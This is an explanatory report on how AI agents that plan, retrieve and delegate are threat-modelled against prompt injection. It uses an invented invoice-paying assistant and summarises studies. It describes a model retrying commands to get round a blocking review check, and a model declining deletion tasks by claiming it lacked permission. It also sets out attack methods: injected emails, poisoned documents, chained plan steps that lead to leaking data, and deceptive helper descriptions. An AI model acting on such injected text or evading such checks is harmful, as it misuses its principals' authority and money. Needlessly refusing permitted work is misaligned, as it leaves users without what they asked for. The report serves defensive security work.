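# Planning, retrieval and delegation in AI agents, and how each is threat-modelled

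## What an agent is and how the three patterns differ

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and see their results. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. In the loop, when the model produces a well-formed request to search a mailbox or run a command, the software carries out the request and returns the result. Most agents combine three patterns: planning a task in several steps, retrieving information when they need it, and delegating parts of the work to other agents. Each pattern creates different ways for a mistake, or text written by an outsider, to cause an action that nobody with authority asked for.

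This report uses one invented but ordinary example throughout. A company's accounts department has an AI assistant that reads supplier invoices from a mailbox, looks up each supplier's bank details in a shared collection of documents, and schedules payments. An accountant types a single request to pay the invoices that came in this week. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can send mail to it, and staff in several departments can edit the collection. Only the assistant and the accountants can schedule a payment.

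### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software first assembles a prompt, the full text that the model will read, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model responds with a final message.

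For the invoice assistant, the first query might produce a call to read the mailbox, and the text of the week's emails is then added to the prompt. The second might produce a search of the collection for a supplier's name, and the third a call to the payment system with an amount, an account number and a date. The model writes the payment call as text, and software that holds the company's credentials carries it out, so the model never accesses the bank directly.

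The prompt usually grows with each call to the model. In Codex, each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, and Bolin says this is done to save computation. An email that the assistant read on its second call is therefore still part of the input on its fortieth. When the text gets too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, and the gist of an early email may well remain.

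Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the same loop as a set of update rules. At step $t$ the agent has a memory $M_t$, which depends on the previous memory, the new observation $O_t$, the previous reasoning $Z_{t-1}$ and the feedback $E_{t-1}$ from the last action:

$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

The model then samples its next piece of reasoning given the memory and the observation, $Z_t \sim P_\theta(Z_t \mid M_t, O_t)$, and its next action given the reasoning and the memory, $A_t \sim \pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t, M_t)$. These rules do not record who wrote each part of the observation or memory. A stranger's email enters as an observation, passes into the memory, and then influences both the reasoning and the action.

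### One stream of text

The model receives the operator's rules, the accountant's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with role tags separating the parts. The interface that Codex uses ranks the roles in its initial prompt in descending priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Developers intend a model to use tool output as information and never to obey it.

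Models follow these labels imperfectly, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures by how much. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which tag surrounded a passage. Only the tags differed, so the classifier could learn only their effect on the activations. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening. It identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's, which shows that style had more influence than the tags. This test used one model, gpt-oss-20b, but user-like text inside tool-output tags gave similar results in other models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent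 leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier registered the least confusion about roles to 70% where it registered the most.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an outsider types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by sending the command and the values separately, so the database cannot run a value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce because it only ever predicts the next token. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly counts delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

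Whether better training could close the gap completely is a question with a partly mathematical answer. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider an observer who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

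$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 when the two distributions never overlap. Error-free guessing needs a TV of 1. At the model's input layer that is out of reach, because the word "pay" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model the surrounding text alters each vector, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap; they do not derive it. They add a separate argument from training: a finite set of examples cannot certify that a model will behave identically across the unlimited number of ways to encode one message.

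The result rules out a guarantee, but it leaves open how rare successful attacks might become, and it does not apply to every design. Pant and colleagues exempt systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, systems that structurally block untrusted text from influencing the parts of the model that control actions, and systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. *ASIDE* (2025) tries a milder change that developers can retrofit to existing models. It gives a token one input vector when the token belongs to an instruction and a different one when it belongs to data. This should help later layers preserve the distinction, but nothing enforces it, because both kinds of token still pass through those layers together.

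### Borrowed authority

Prompt injection is text that makes a model reading it follow someone else's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives through tools or documents. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when most discussion assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper showed that instructions on a web page, invisible to a human reader, could affect Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, and noted that an attacker could also send an email to an assistant that processes mail. David C gives a plainer example, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it.

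How much harm follows depends on what the system has permission to do. The standard reference is *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy (1988) recalls a commercial computing service whose compiler kept usage statistics in a protected directory. The operators had given the compiler permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

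Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the operators and the user, with no way to keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy disliked the obvious fixes because checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would have written to that file using only the user's authority.

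The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority to pay comes from the company, an email's author has none, and the call that reaches the payment system looks the same whichever text prompted it. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable", because Hardy's problem had a fix and this one may not. That leaves limiting the damage, and the usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts shows what can happen without it, using a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments. The logs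 look normal because a trusted agent made every call.

Least privilege does not solve the invoice case, because the assistant needs its permission to pay. Under a stricter rule, which David C credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, this rule prevents the assistant from doing its job, because it pays after reading mail from outsiders, who may not move the company's money. A designer must either split the job so that the component that reads the mail cannot pay, or reject the rule and put some check between the model and the bank.

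Where to put a split or a check depends on the system's trust boundaries, the points where information or authority passes between parts that are trusted differently. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the boundary between the public internet and a private network as an example, and advises that calls across a boundary often need authorisation, while data that crosses may need validating or blocking. The invoice assistant has one boundary where email enters the prompt, another where documents from the collection enter it, and a third where the model's output becomes a payment. Ordinary software can apply exact rules at the payment boundary because a payment call has an amount and an account number, whereas the other two boundaries admit free text.

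It also matters whether an attack changes the system's control flow or its data flow, because a defence against the first can be useless against the second. Control flow is which actions the system takes and in what order; data flow is the values that pass between them. In a conventional program the programmer writes the control flow, but in an agent the language model decides it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security foundation, treats this as a fundamental part of an agent's autonomy. An email that causes the assistant to schedule an extra payment changes the control flow. If the shared collection contains a false account number, the assistant takes the same actions the accountant intended, in the same order, but sends the money to a thief.

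### Planning, retrieval and delegation

Planning means dividing a task into steps, and agents differ in when they commit to those steps. A step-by-step agent chooses each action after reading the result of the last one, a pattern called ReAct. A fixed-plan agent settles its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted data. Some systems divide the work between a planner, which produces the steps, and an executor, which carries them out. Nowaczyk (2025) notes in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that a step-by-step loop can run out of control if it has no limits, while a plan made in advance can become outdated as circumstances change. The step-by-step invoice assistant opens an email and then decides what to do about it. The fixed-plan version commits to reading, looking up and scheduling before it opens anything, which makes it much harder for an email to add a step.

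Retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks. In its simplest form, software searches a collection once, using the user's question, and pastes the best matches into the prompt. In on-demand retrieval, the agent decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Arunkumar and colleagues treat retrieval as part of the memory update $\mu$ above, which fits because a passage the agent finds becomes part of what every later step works from. An attacker can plant a false document that the system finds and accepts. This attack, called knowledge poisoning, works even if the agent obeys no instruction from the attacker. The invoice assistant is exposed because it searches the collection for the fact that a thief would most like to change.

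In delegation, an agent called the orchestrator assigns subtasks to sub-agents, which perform them and report back. Willison's *Building effective agents* gives the example of running searches against several sources and combining the results. The joint guidance adds that some systems create their own sub-agents as they run. The invoice job might have one sub-agent for mail, one for bank details and one for payments. If each works from its own prompt and returns only a summary, the orchestrator never sees the original email, and a false statement reaches it in the words of one of its own sub-agents. The orchestrator also passes permissions down to the sub-agents, and somebody has to decide how many each one gets.

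Real systems combine these patterns. The tool list that Bolin prints for Codex includes tools for updating the task plan, searching the web and running shell commands, as well as a weather service from an outside server. Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers only its own shell tool, and tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Nowaczyk describes the patterns as composable, so one system might interleave reasoning and action, retrieve documents and run a supervisor with several workers. Failures can then pass from one pattern to the next. In another of the joint guidance's hypothetical cases, a small orchestration flaw causes planning, retrieval and execution agents to keep replanning and handing off vague subtasks until resources run short. Some agents produce false output, others accept it as true, and one of them then picks a malicious tool.

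OWASP lists the three patterns in a table of ten, meant to give people who analyse such systems consistent terms. The entries are reflective, task-oriented, hierarchical, coordinating, distributed, human-in-the-loop, self-learning, retrieval-based, planning and context-aware agents. Delegation covers two entries, because OWASP lists agents arranged in a hierarchy separately from an agent that coordinates specialists. Each entry has a description of about a sentence and an example. OWASP treats a detailed discussion of the patterns as out of scope, and the table does not cover what can go wrong in each one.

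### Threat modelling

That job is threat modelling, which the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Practitioners organise it around four questions. They answer "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system, which for the assistant includes the mailbox, the collection, the model, the payment system and the boundaries between them. They answer "What can go wrong?" with a list of threats, and "What are we going to do about it?" by matching each threat with a design change or a decision to accept the risk. The Manifesto's last question is whether the team did "a good enough job". Shostack (2024), who first put forward the four questions, asks only whether it was a good job in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. The Manifesto's wording suits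 agents better, because nobody can yet promise a model that ignores every injected instruction.

A threat description is of little use to a designer unless it is precise. Microsoft asks for the attacker, the preconditions, what the attacker does and the consequences. Attacks on agents need a slightly different form, because the attacker often has no account on the system and exploits no bug in its code, but can put text where an agent will read it. Later sections therefore give four facts about each attack: what the attacker can write to, where that text enters, what it reaches, and what stops it. For example, an email might ask the invoice assistant to pay a supplier at a new account. The attacker can write to the mailbox. The text enters when the software appends the email to the prompt, and it reaches the account number in the payment call. A rule in the payment software that accepts only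 the account on file would stop the attack, provided that the attacker cannot also change that record.

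## How a tool result changes the next action

A step-by-step agent reads each tool result immediately before deciding what to do next, so any outsider's instructions in that result are the newest text in the prompt when it decides. Harm still depends on whether the model acts on them and whether the surrounding software allows the action. Published tests usually report a single percentage, so a model that resists injected instructions can get the same score as one that never read them.

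### Thought, action, observation

The step-by-step pattern is named after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting. The researchers did not retrain PaLM-540B, a Google language model, but gave it one to six worked examples in which written thoughts alternated with actions. The model then wrote its own thoughts and actions in the same format, and it did better than versions that only reasoned or only acted.

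In these terms, the invoice assistant's first thought is that it needs this week's invoices. Its first action is a call to read the mailbox, and its first observation is the text of the emails. It bases its next thought on that text. Today's agents usually request tools through a structured interface, but the order is the same.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this order makes web agents insecure by design, because text written by outsiders reaches the model just as it chooses what to click or submit, often while it is logged in as the user. The problem remains even when the tools are trustworthy. In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to summarise product reviews. The tool fetches the reviews correctly, but one of them contains instructions, and the agent responds by adding an item to the cart, which is also a valid call but not one the user requested. Piet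 and colleagues conclude that ReAct is the wrong default on the web, where sellers, reviewers and advertisers may all write to the same page, and that an agent should settle its plan before reading any of their text.

### Three conditions for harm

For a single injected instruction, the probability of harm is a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{meets}) \times P(\text{follows} \mid \text{meets}) \times P(\text{permitted} \mid \text{follows})$$

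The agent must meet the instruction (the text must reach the model), the model must follow it by attempting the action, and the system must permit the attempt. Each probability in the formula is conditional on the step before, so these events need not be independent.

The first factor depends on the task and on where the attacker can write. The second depends on the model and on how the attacker words the instruction. The third depends on ordinary software, such as a permission system or a rule that the payment system pays only the account on file. Suppose the invoice assistant opens a malicious email in 90% of runs and attempts the payment in 10% of those. If the payment system pays any account it is given, the attack succeeds in 9% of runs. If it pays only the account on file, the attack never succeeds, even though the model is just as easy to fool.

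Most tests measure only the first two factors, because the tools are simulated and every call goes through. The attack success rate from such a test estimates harm for an agent with no check between the model and its tools.

Estimating the third factor takes some care, because an agent can respond to a refusal by looking for another route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a check in Codex called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands and can block them. OpenAI tested how two models responded to a block. The older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test involved no attacker, but the result matters for attacks too, because a designer has to consider every route to the same harm, including those that open after the first call fails.

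A permission check also cannot stop an attack that works through an action the task requires. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, but an injected instruction makes the agent buy a copy from another seller. The check allows the purchase because the agent has permission to buy a watch.

### Where the injected text appears

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, May 2026) separates the first two factors. Rashidi built 20 office tasks involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions, each with a normal sequence of three tool calls. Rashidi then added an injected instruction to one tool's result, varying its position from first to fifth, and ran each task once at each position. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's target, such as an email address or a file path, appeared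 in a call to a tool that takes an action, such as sending mail. This never happened without an injection.

The results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, were as follows:

| Position of the injected result | Trials | Agent met the injection | Model followed it | Attack success rate | Followed, among those met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
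| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall in the attack success rate came from the agent reading fewer injections, rather than from the model becoming more resistant as it worked. In one task, the user asked which meetings were scheduled for the week. When the injection was in the calendar, the agent read it and emailed an outside address. When Rashidi moved the injection to the contact list, the agent answered from the calendar and never opened the contacts. The second position produced four successes, where between four and five would be expected if the model had kept following two in every three injections it read.

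The agent encountered the injection seven times at both the second and third positions, so the drop from four successes to two came from the model following it less often. Rashidi suggests that after two harmless results the model has a settled picture of the task, which makes a late instruction look irrelevant, but also notes that tasks that reach a third call may differ from the rest in other ways. The counts are too small to decide between these explanations. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between 12 of 18 at the first position and 2 of 7 at the third, so chance could easily explain it.

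The zeros at the fourth and fifth positions are even weaker evidence. Every task needed only three tools, so the agent reached those positions only when it made calls the task did not require. It did so in five trials and ignored the injection each time. A bug in the test software also kept the injected text from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and position, which Rashidi counts as lost exposure.

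The invoice assistant would get little protection from any of this. It has to read the mail, look up the account and then pay, so it cannot answer after one call. An injection in the shared collection would reach the model almost as reliably as one in the mailbox. The file tasks in Rashidi's study also needed more than one call, since an agent must find a file before it can read it. In those tasks, the attack succeeded in two of four trials at the first position and three of four at the second.

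Rashidi recommends cleaning at least the first tool result before the model reads it, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks occurred there, and also cleaning the second for tasks that involve files. That share depends on the study's equal number of trials at each position, whereas a real attacker would choose the position. With only the first result cleaned, 5 of the 20 tasks would still have been open to attack at the second or third result, including three of the four file tasks. An attacker who could put the instruction in every result might have succeeded in as many as 15 tasks, the number in which at least one position worked.

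### A zero with two causes

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, had an attack success rate of 0% at every position in the same study. In 9 of the 20 trials at the first position, it called no tools, so it could not have read the injection. These included all four deletion tasks, where it declined, said it lacked permission or suggested manual steps. It also called no tools in 9 of the 20 tasks when Rashidi injected nothing, so it was not reacting to the attack.

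In the other 11 trials, Haiku called at least one tool, encountered the injection and did not follow it. This is evidence of resistance, though 11 trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. Rashidi warns that Haiku's score would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% in a job that forced it to use tools. The 11 trials in which Haiku did use tools suggest otherwise, but they don't show how it would have behaved in the nine tasks it avoided.

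### Wording and limits on the loop

Rashidi also varied the injection's wording while keeping it in the first result. GPT-4o-mini encountered it in 18 or 19 of 20 trials with each wording, so any difference in success had to come from how the model responded after encountering it. A plain instruction succeeded in 25% of trials, one that claimed to help the user in 55%, one that claimed authority in 60%, and one that assigned the model a new role in 75%. No version differed significantly from the authority version, although the plain instruction came close (p = 0.054). A filter that looks for urgent or official language would miss the plain instruction, which still sometimes worked.

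The injections in five tasks never succeeded at any position. Rashidi observes that these injections asked for something remote from the user's request, such as adding a secret recipient to a thank-you email, whereas forwarding a financial report to a supposed regulator is a small step from finding and summarising it. The study did not vary this distance separately, so its effect on success remains a guess. If the guess is right, the invoice assistant is vulnerable because a thief would want it to make a payment, which is already its job.

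Limiting the number of rounds is a common safeguard against agents that run on without finishing. The study has conflicting figures on whether such a limit also reduces injection. The abstract reports stable injection success rates with limits of three, five and seven rounds, but a diagram of the study design gives 10% for a limit of three and 65% for the other two. The detailed counts support the abstract, with 12, 12 and 13 successes in 20 trials at the first position. The diagram's 10% matches the rate at the third position and is probably a mistake. An injection in the first tool result needs only one more call to do its damage, which explains why the rates are stable.

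These results come from 460 trials with simulated tools on two small, old models, so the percentages do not describe the models that companies deploy today. The study is most useful for its method of counting exposure and compliance separately.

### Resistance in newer models

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, contains 1,054 test cases, each with the injection in the first tool result. GPT-4, run in a ReAct loop, followed the injected instruction in 24% of them.

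Developers now train models specifically to resist prompt injection. OpenAI trains and tests its models against injections written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reduced the direct figure to 0.01% and the indirect one to 0.21%, according to OpenAI. Tool results therefore remain a weaker point than the user's own messages.

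The 0.21% rate probably understates how often attacks succeed, since the test attacks come from the same approach that OpenAI used in training. An outside test used 1,810 attacks from public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts against GPT-6 Astra would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% is higher than the 0.21% partly because it allows 15 attempts instead of one.

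Anthropic reports lower rates on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts. According to The Decoder, the rates were 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank their models. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 2%.

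None of these figures covers the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Resistance has been improving from one release to the next, but a model's score does not necessarily apply to its successor or to other uses of the same model. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

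### Repeated and adaptive attacks

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that repeated attempts are far from independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have reached 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The most likely explanation is that the scenarios differ in difficulty, so attacks succeed quickly in some and never in others. The success rate against Opus 4.6 flattened in the same way when the model operated a computer, reaching 78.6% after 200 attempts without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

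The agent's resistance does not collapse completely, but the single-attempt rate is a poor measure of how safe it is from a persistent attacker. Anyone who knows the address of the invoice mailbox can send a hundred emails with almost no effort, and the attack succeeds if any one of them works.

Repetition is also a crude strategy. An adaptive attacker studies the system and changes the attack when it fails. The Gray Swan attacks that OpenAI used came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's release, so the attackers could not have tailored them to the released model. Such a test measures how a new model handles existing attacks, but not the new ones that people will write to break it.

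*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its own rules, and prompt injections. The attacker has the advantage because a defender has to settle on a model or filter and release it, after which attackers can examine it for as long as they like. If a fixed set of attacks rarely succeeds, its success rate is therefore only a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, and it doesn't show how much higher the true rate is.

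OpenAI accepts a version of this conclusion. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Defences have improved since then, so fewer attackers have the skill and patience to succeed, but the designer of a payment system still can't assume that today's attack success rate will hold next month.

An attacker can influence some of the three factors more than others. Placing the text where the agent is sure to look raises the first, and rewording it raises the second. Neither affects a rule in the payment software that compares the account number with the one on file, nor does sending more emails. But the rule checks only the account number, so it would not stop an injected instruction to pay a genuine supplier twice.

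## Attacks on the plan itself

In an agent with a separate planner and executor, an attacker who changes the plan can change many tool calls at once, even if the executor works as designed.

### Planner and executor

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a typical version of this design in *PEAR*. Their planner receives the user's request, the current state of the accounts or calendar, and a catalogue of tools that it is not allowed to call. The only tool it can use reads data. It writes a numbered plan in which each step names a tool and the values to give it. The executor has instructions to carry out the steps in order, without skipping or adding any, and to report the results. The planner reads the report and can then write a new plan.

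In the invoice example, the planner would write steps to read the week's mail, look up each supplier's account and schedule the payments, and the executor would make the tool calls. Splitting the two jobs does not by itself produce a fixed-plan agent, because the planner reads the results before it replans, so a supplier's email can still influence later steps.

An attacker could alter the plan in five places:

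- **The planner's input**, which includes the request and any documents the planner reads before it starts.
- **The message to the executor**, which carries the plan.
- **The executor's report**, which may repeat text from emails or web pages.
- **The saved plan**, which many systems store between steps and show to the planner again.
- **The descriptions of available helpers**, which the planner reads to decide which tool or sub-agent should do each step.

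A plan is also easy to cut short. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that in current systems the plan is ordinary text in the model's context, and nothing outside the model enforces it. The study found 56 recorded runs, 38.1% of its sample, in which the agent stopped before completing its declared steps. In one, the first search failed and the agent named an answer, skipping the other five steps. An injected note that the bank details are already verified might make the invoice assistant skip the lookup in the same way.

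### Injection at three points

PEAR has 84 user tasks, adapted from the earlier benchmark AgentDojo, in four simulated settings: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, travel, and an office workspace. Dong and colleagues also wrote 120 attack tasks, with ten harmful actions, ten privacy leaks and ten attempts to exhaust the system's resources in each setting. For the injection tests, they paired every user task with each harmful action and privacy leak from its setting, which gave 1,680 combinations.

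The attack success rates for harmful actions, such as a recurring payment to the attacker, were:

| Where the researchers added the text | Component that reads it next | GPT models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner start (the planner's input) | Planner | 82% | 89% |
| Executor start (the message to the executor) | Executor | 61% | 85% |
| Executor end (the executor's report) | Planner | 76% | 78% |

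The GPT system used GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and the Gemini system used Gemini 2.5 Flash in both roles. All are small models from 2025. The wording of the injected text also differed between the families, so the table can't show which family is safer.

Dong and colleagues say the figures at planner start are high because the planner influences the whole task, while a misled executor usually spoils only one part of it. The GPT results fit this explanation well, because both of the higher figures come from text that the planner reads, which includes the executor's report. The Gemini results fit less well, because injection succeeded more often at executor start than at executor end.

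These rates assume that the attacker can write directly into the system's internal messages. In a further test, PEAR lets the attacker rewrite the standing instructions of either component. Someone with that access has already broken into the system. Of the three conditions for harm, PEAR guarantees that the model encounters the injection and measures how often the model follows it. An outsider would first have to get the injection to the model, probably inside an email or document the system would read anyway.

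*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested this attack from outside by injecting text into the planner's input that imitated a tool result or a retrieved document. Against Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model, the attack reportedly succeeded 81% of the time when the task was a financial report and 44% when it was a travel plan. Wang concludes that specific goals, with dates and budgets, leave the planner less room to go wrong. This is uncertain because Wang counted an attack as successful when a checker running on the same model flagged the plan as having drifted. The lower figure could mean that travel plans held up better or that the checker missed more of the changes.

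### Better planners and risk

The planner also matters more than the executor for ordinary work. PEAR's system completed 71.8% of user tasks with GPT-5-mini as planner and the weaker GPT-5-nano as executor, but 48.7% with the roles reversed, which was worse than using GPT-5-nano for both (57.7%). The Gemini models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An operator who wants to save money should therefore choose a cheaper executor before a cheaper planner.

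Dong and colleagues also report that more useful pairings were more vulnerable. The evidence is thin. It comes from tests in which the user openly requests something harmful, with only three pairings per model family. The three GPT pairings differed by less than three percentage points in usefulness, and the most useful carried out 82.5% of the harmful requests, while a slightly less useful one carried out 85%. Developers have also made newer models both more capable and more resistant to injection, so greater capability need not bring greater vulnerability.

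Memory had a clearer effect. A pairing of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini completed about 70% of tasks when neither the planner nor the executor could see earlier steps, and 87% when only the planner could. Giving the executor memory as well did not raise completion further. Designers therefore have a good reason to save the planner's history, but anyone who can edit that history can influence the planner.

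### Steps that fit the task

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker edits an agent's stored plan. One target was Agent-E, a web agent whose planner writes subtasks for a separate browsing component. After each step, the planner compares progress with the stored plan and adjusts the plan. The attacker could add text to the stored context, but could not change the user's request, the web pages, the standing instructions or the code. Patlan and colleagues call adding steps to the stored plan "plan injection".

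In attacks that aimed to leak private data, success depended on how well the new steps fitted the user's task:

| Added steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the task | 0% |
| On the same topic as the task | 35.6% |
| A chain of reasons leading from the user's goal to the attacker's | 53.3% |

Suppose the user asks for a recipe. The planner compares a bare instruction to send the user's address to another website with the request, and rejects it because it is unrelated to cooking. The chained version adds steps that each provide a plausible reason for the next. It first adds a search for nearby restaurants that serve the dish, then a lookup of the user's address, supposedly to find the closest one, and finally a step to send that address to the attacker's site.

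Agent-E's planner checked whether a step was relevant, but a step can be relevant without the user having authorised it. For the invoice assistant, sending a supplier a list of recent payments looks like a normal part of paying invoices, so a planner that checks only for relevance would probably accept that step whoever wrote it.

The attack's success also depended on the attacker's goal. Added steps on the same topic changed the agent's answer to questions of opinion in 94.7% of runs, but to questions of fact in only 18.7%. Unlike an opinion, a false fact can conflict with what the agent finds on the web.

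Patlan and colleagues then tried two common defences on 45 browsing tasks. They tagged web content as data and added safety rules to the agent's standing instructions. These defences greatly reduced ordinary prompt injection from web pages, but chained additions to the stored context still succeeded in 46% of attempts against Agent-E and 63% against Browser-use, an agent with no separate planner. This is probably because the false steps were in the agent's own notes, outside the tagged web content. Both agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for their main decisions, and the researchers' early experiments suggest that stronger reasoning models resist better.

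They recommend storage that guarantees the integrity of what it holds. For example, software could attach a cryptographic code to each plan when saving it, and refuse to load a plan that no longer matches its code. This would detect edits made in storage, but not a bad step that the planner wrote itself after reading a malicious document.

### A helper that is never used

An attacker can also compromise a planner before any user makes a request. When an operator adds a new helper, the system usually copies the supplier's description of it into the planner's prompt, and the description stays there for every later task. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this a registration-time injection channel.

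The researchers built a system with a planner and seven helpers, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. They changed only the description of the database helper, keeping its true account of what the helper does and adding text meant to influence the planner. The additions distorted how the planner divided the task, which helper it chose for each part, and what instructions it gave. The researchers tried eight strategies. With honest descriptions, the system solved 84% of the tasks.

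| Distortion | Strategy | Effect on the plans | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the task | Too many subtasks | Subtasks per task rose from 2.0 to 6.3 | 69% |
| Division of the task | Too few subtasks | Subtasks per task fell from 2.0 to 1.0 | 73% |
| Division of the task | Needless checking | Subtasks that only check others rose from 5% to 49% | 57% |
| Choice of helper | Overuse of one helper | Plans using the command-line helper rose from 2% to 13% | 73% |
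| Choice of helper | Exclusion of one helper | Plans using the web helper fell from 60% to 4% | 37% |
| Instructions | Excessive effort | Subtasks demanding unnecessary work rose from 40% to 54% | 67% |
| Instructions | Missing handovers | Subtasks failing to request a result needed later rose from 20% to 56% | 73% |
| Instructions | Early assumptions | Subtasks settling too soon on one reading of an unclear request rose from 10% to 19% | 75% |

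The percentages of tasks solved are consistent with a set of 51 tasks. Drops of five or six tasks could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the falls to 57% and 37%. Among the strategies, needless checking also more than doubled the number of tokens used, and splitting tasks too finely more than doubled the running time.

The attack did not require the database helper to take part. In one example, the user asked how many more layers one well-known language model has than another. The normal plan was two web searches and a subtraction. With the altered description, the planner produced seven subtasks under one strategy. Under another, it dropped the web helper and left a general reasoning helper to supply the facts. None of the attacked plans included the database helper, so monitoring it would not have revealed the attack and restricting its permissions would not have prevented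 it.

These attacks made the system slower or less accurate but were not designed to steal anything. Combining them with another weakness might make theft possible. Suppose the company adds a currency-conversion helper, and an attacker has written in its description that document searches give outdated bank details. The planner might then skip the lookup and take the account number from the email. Yu and colleagues did not test such a combination.

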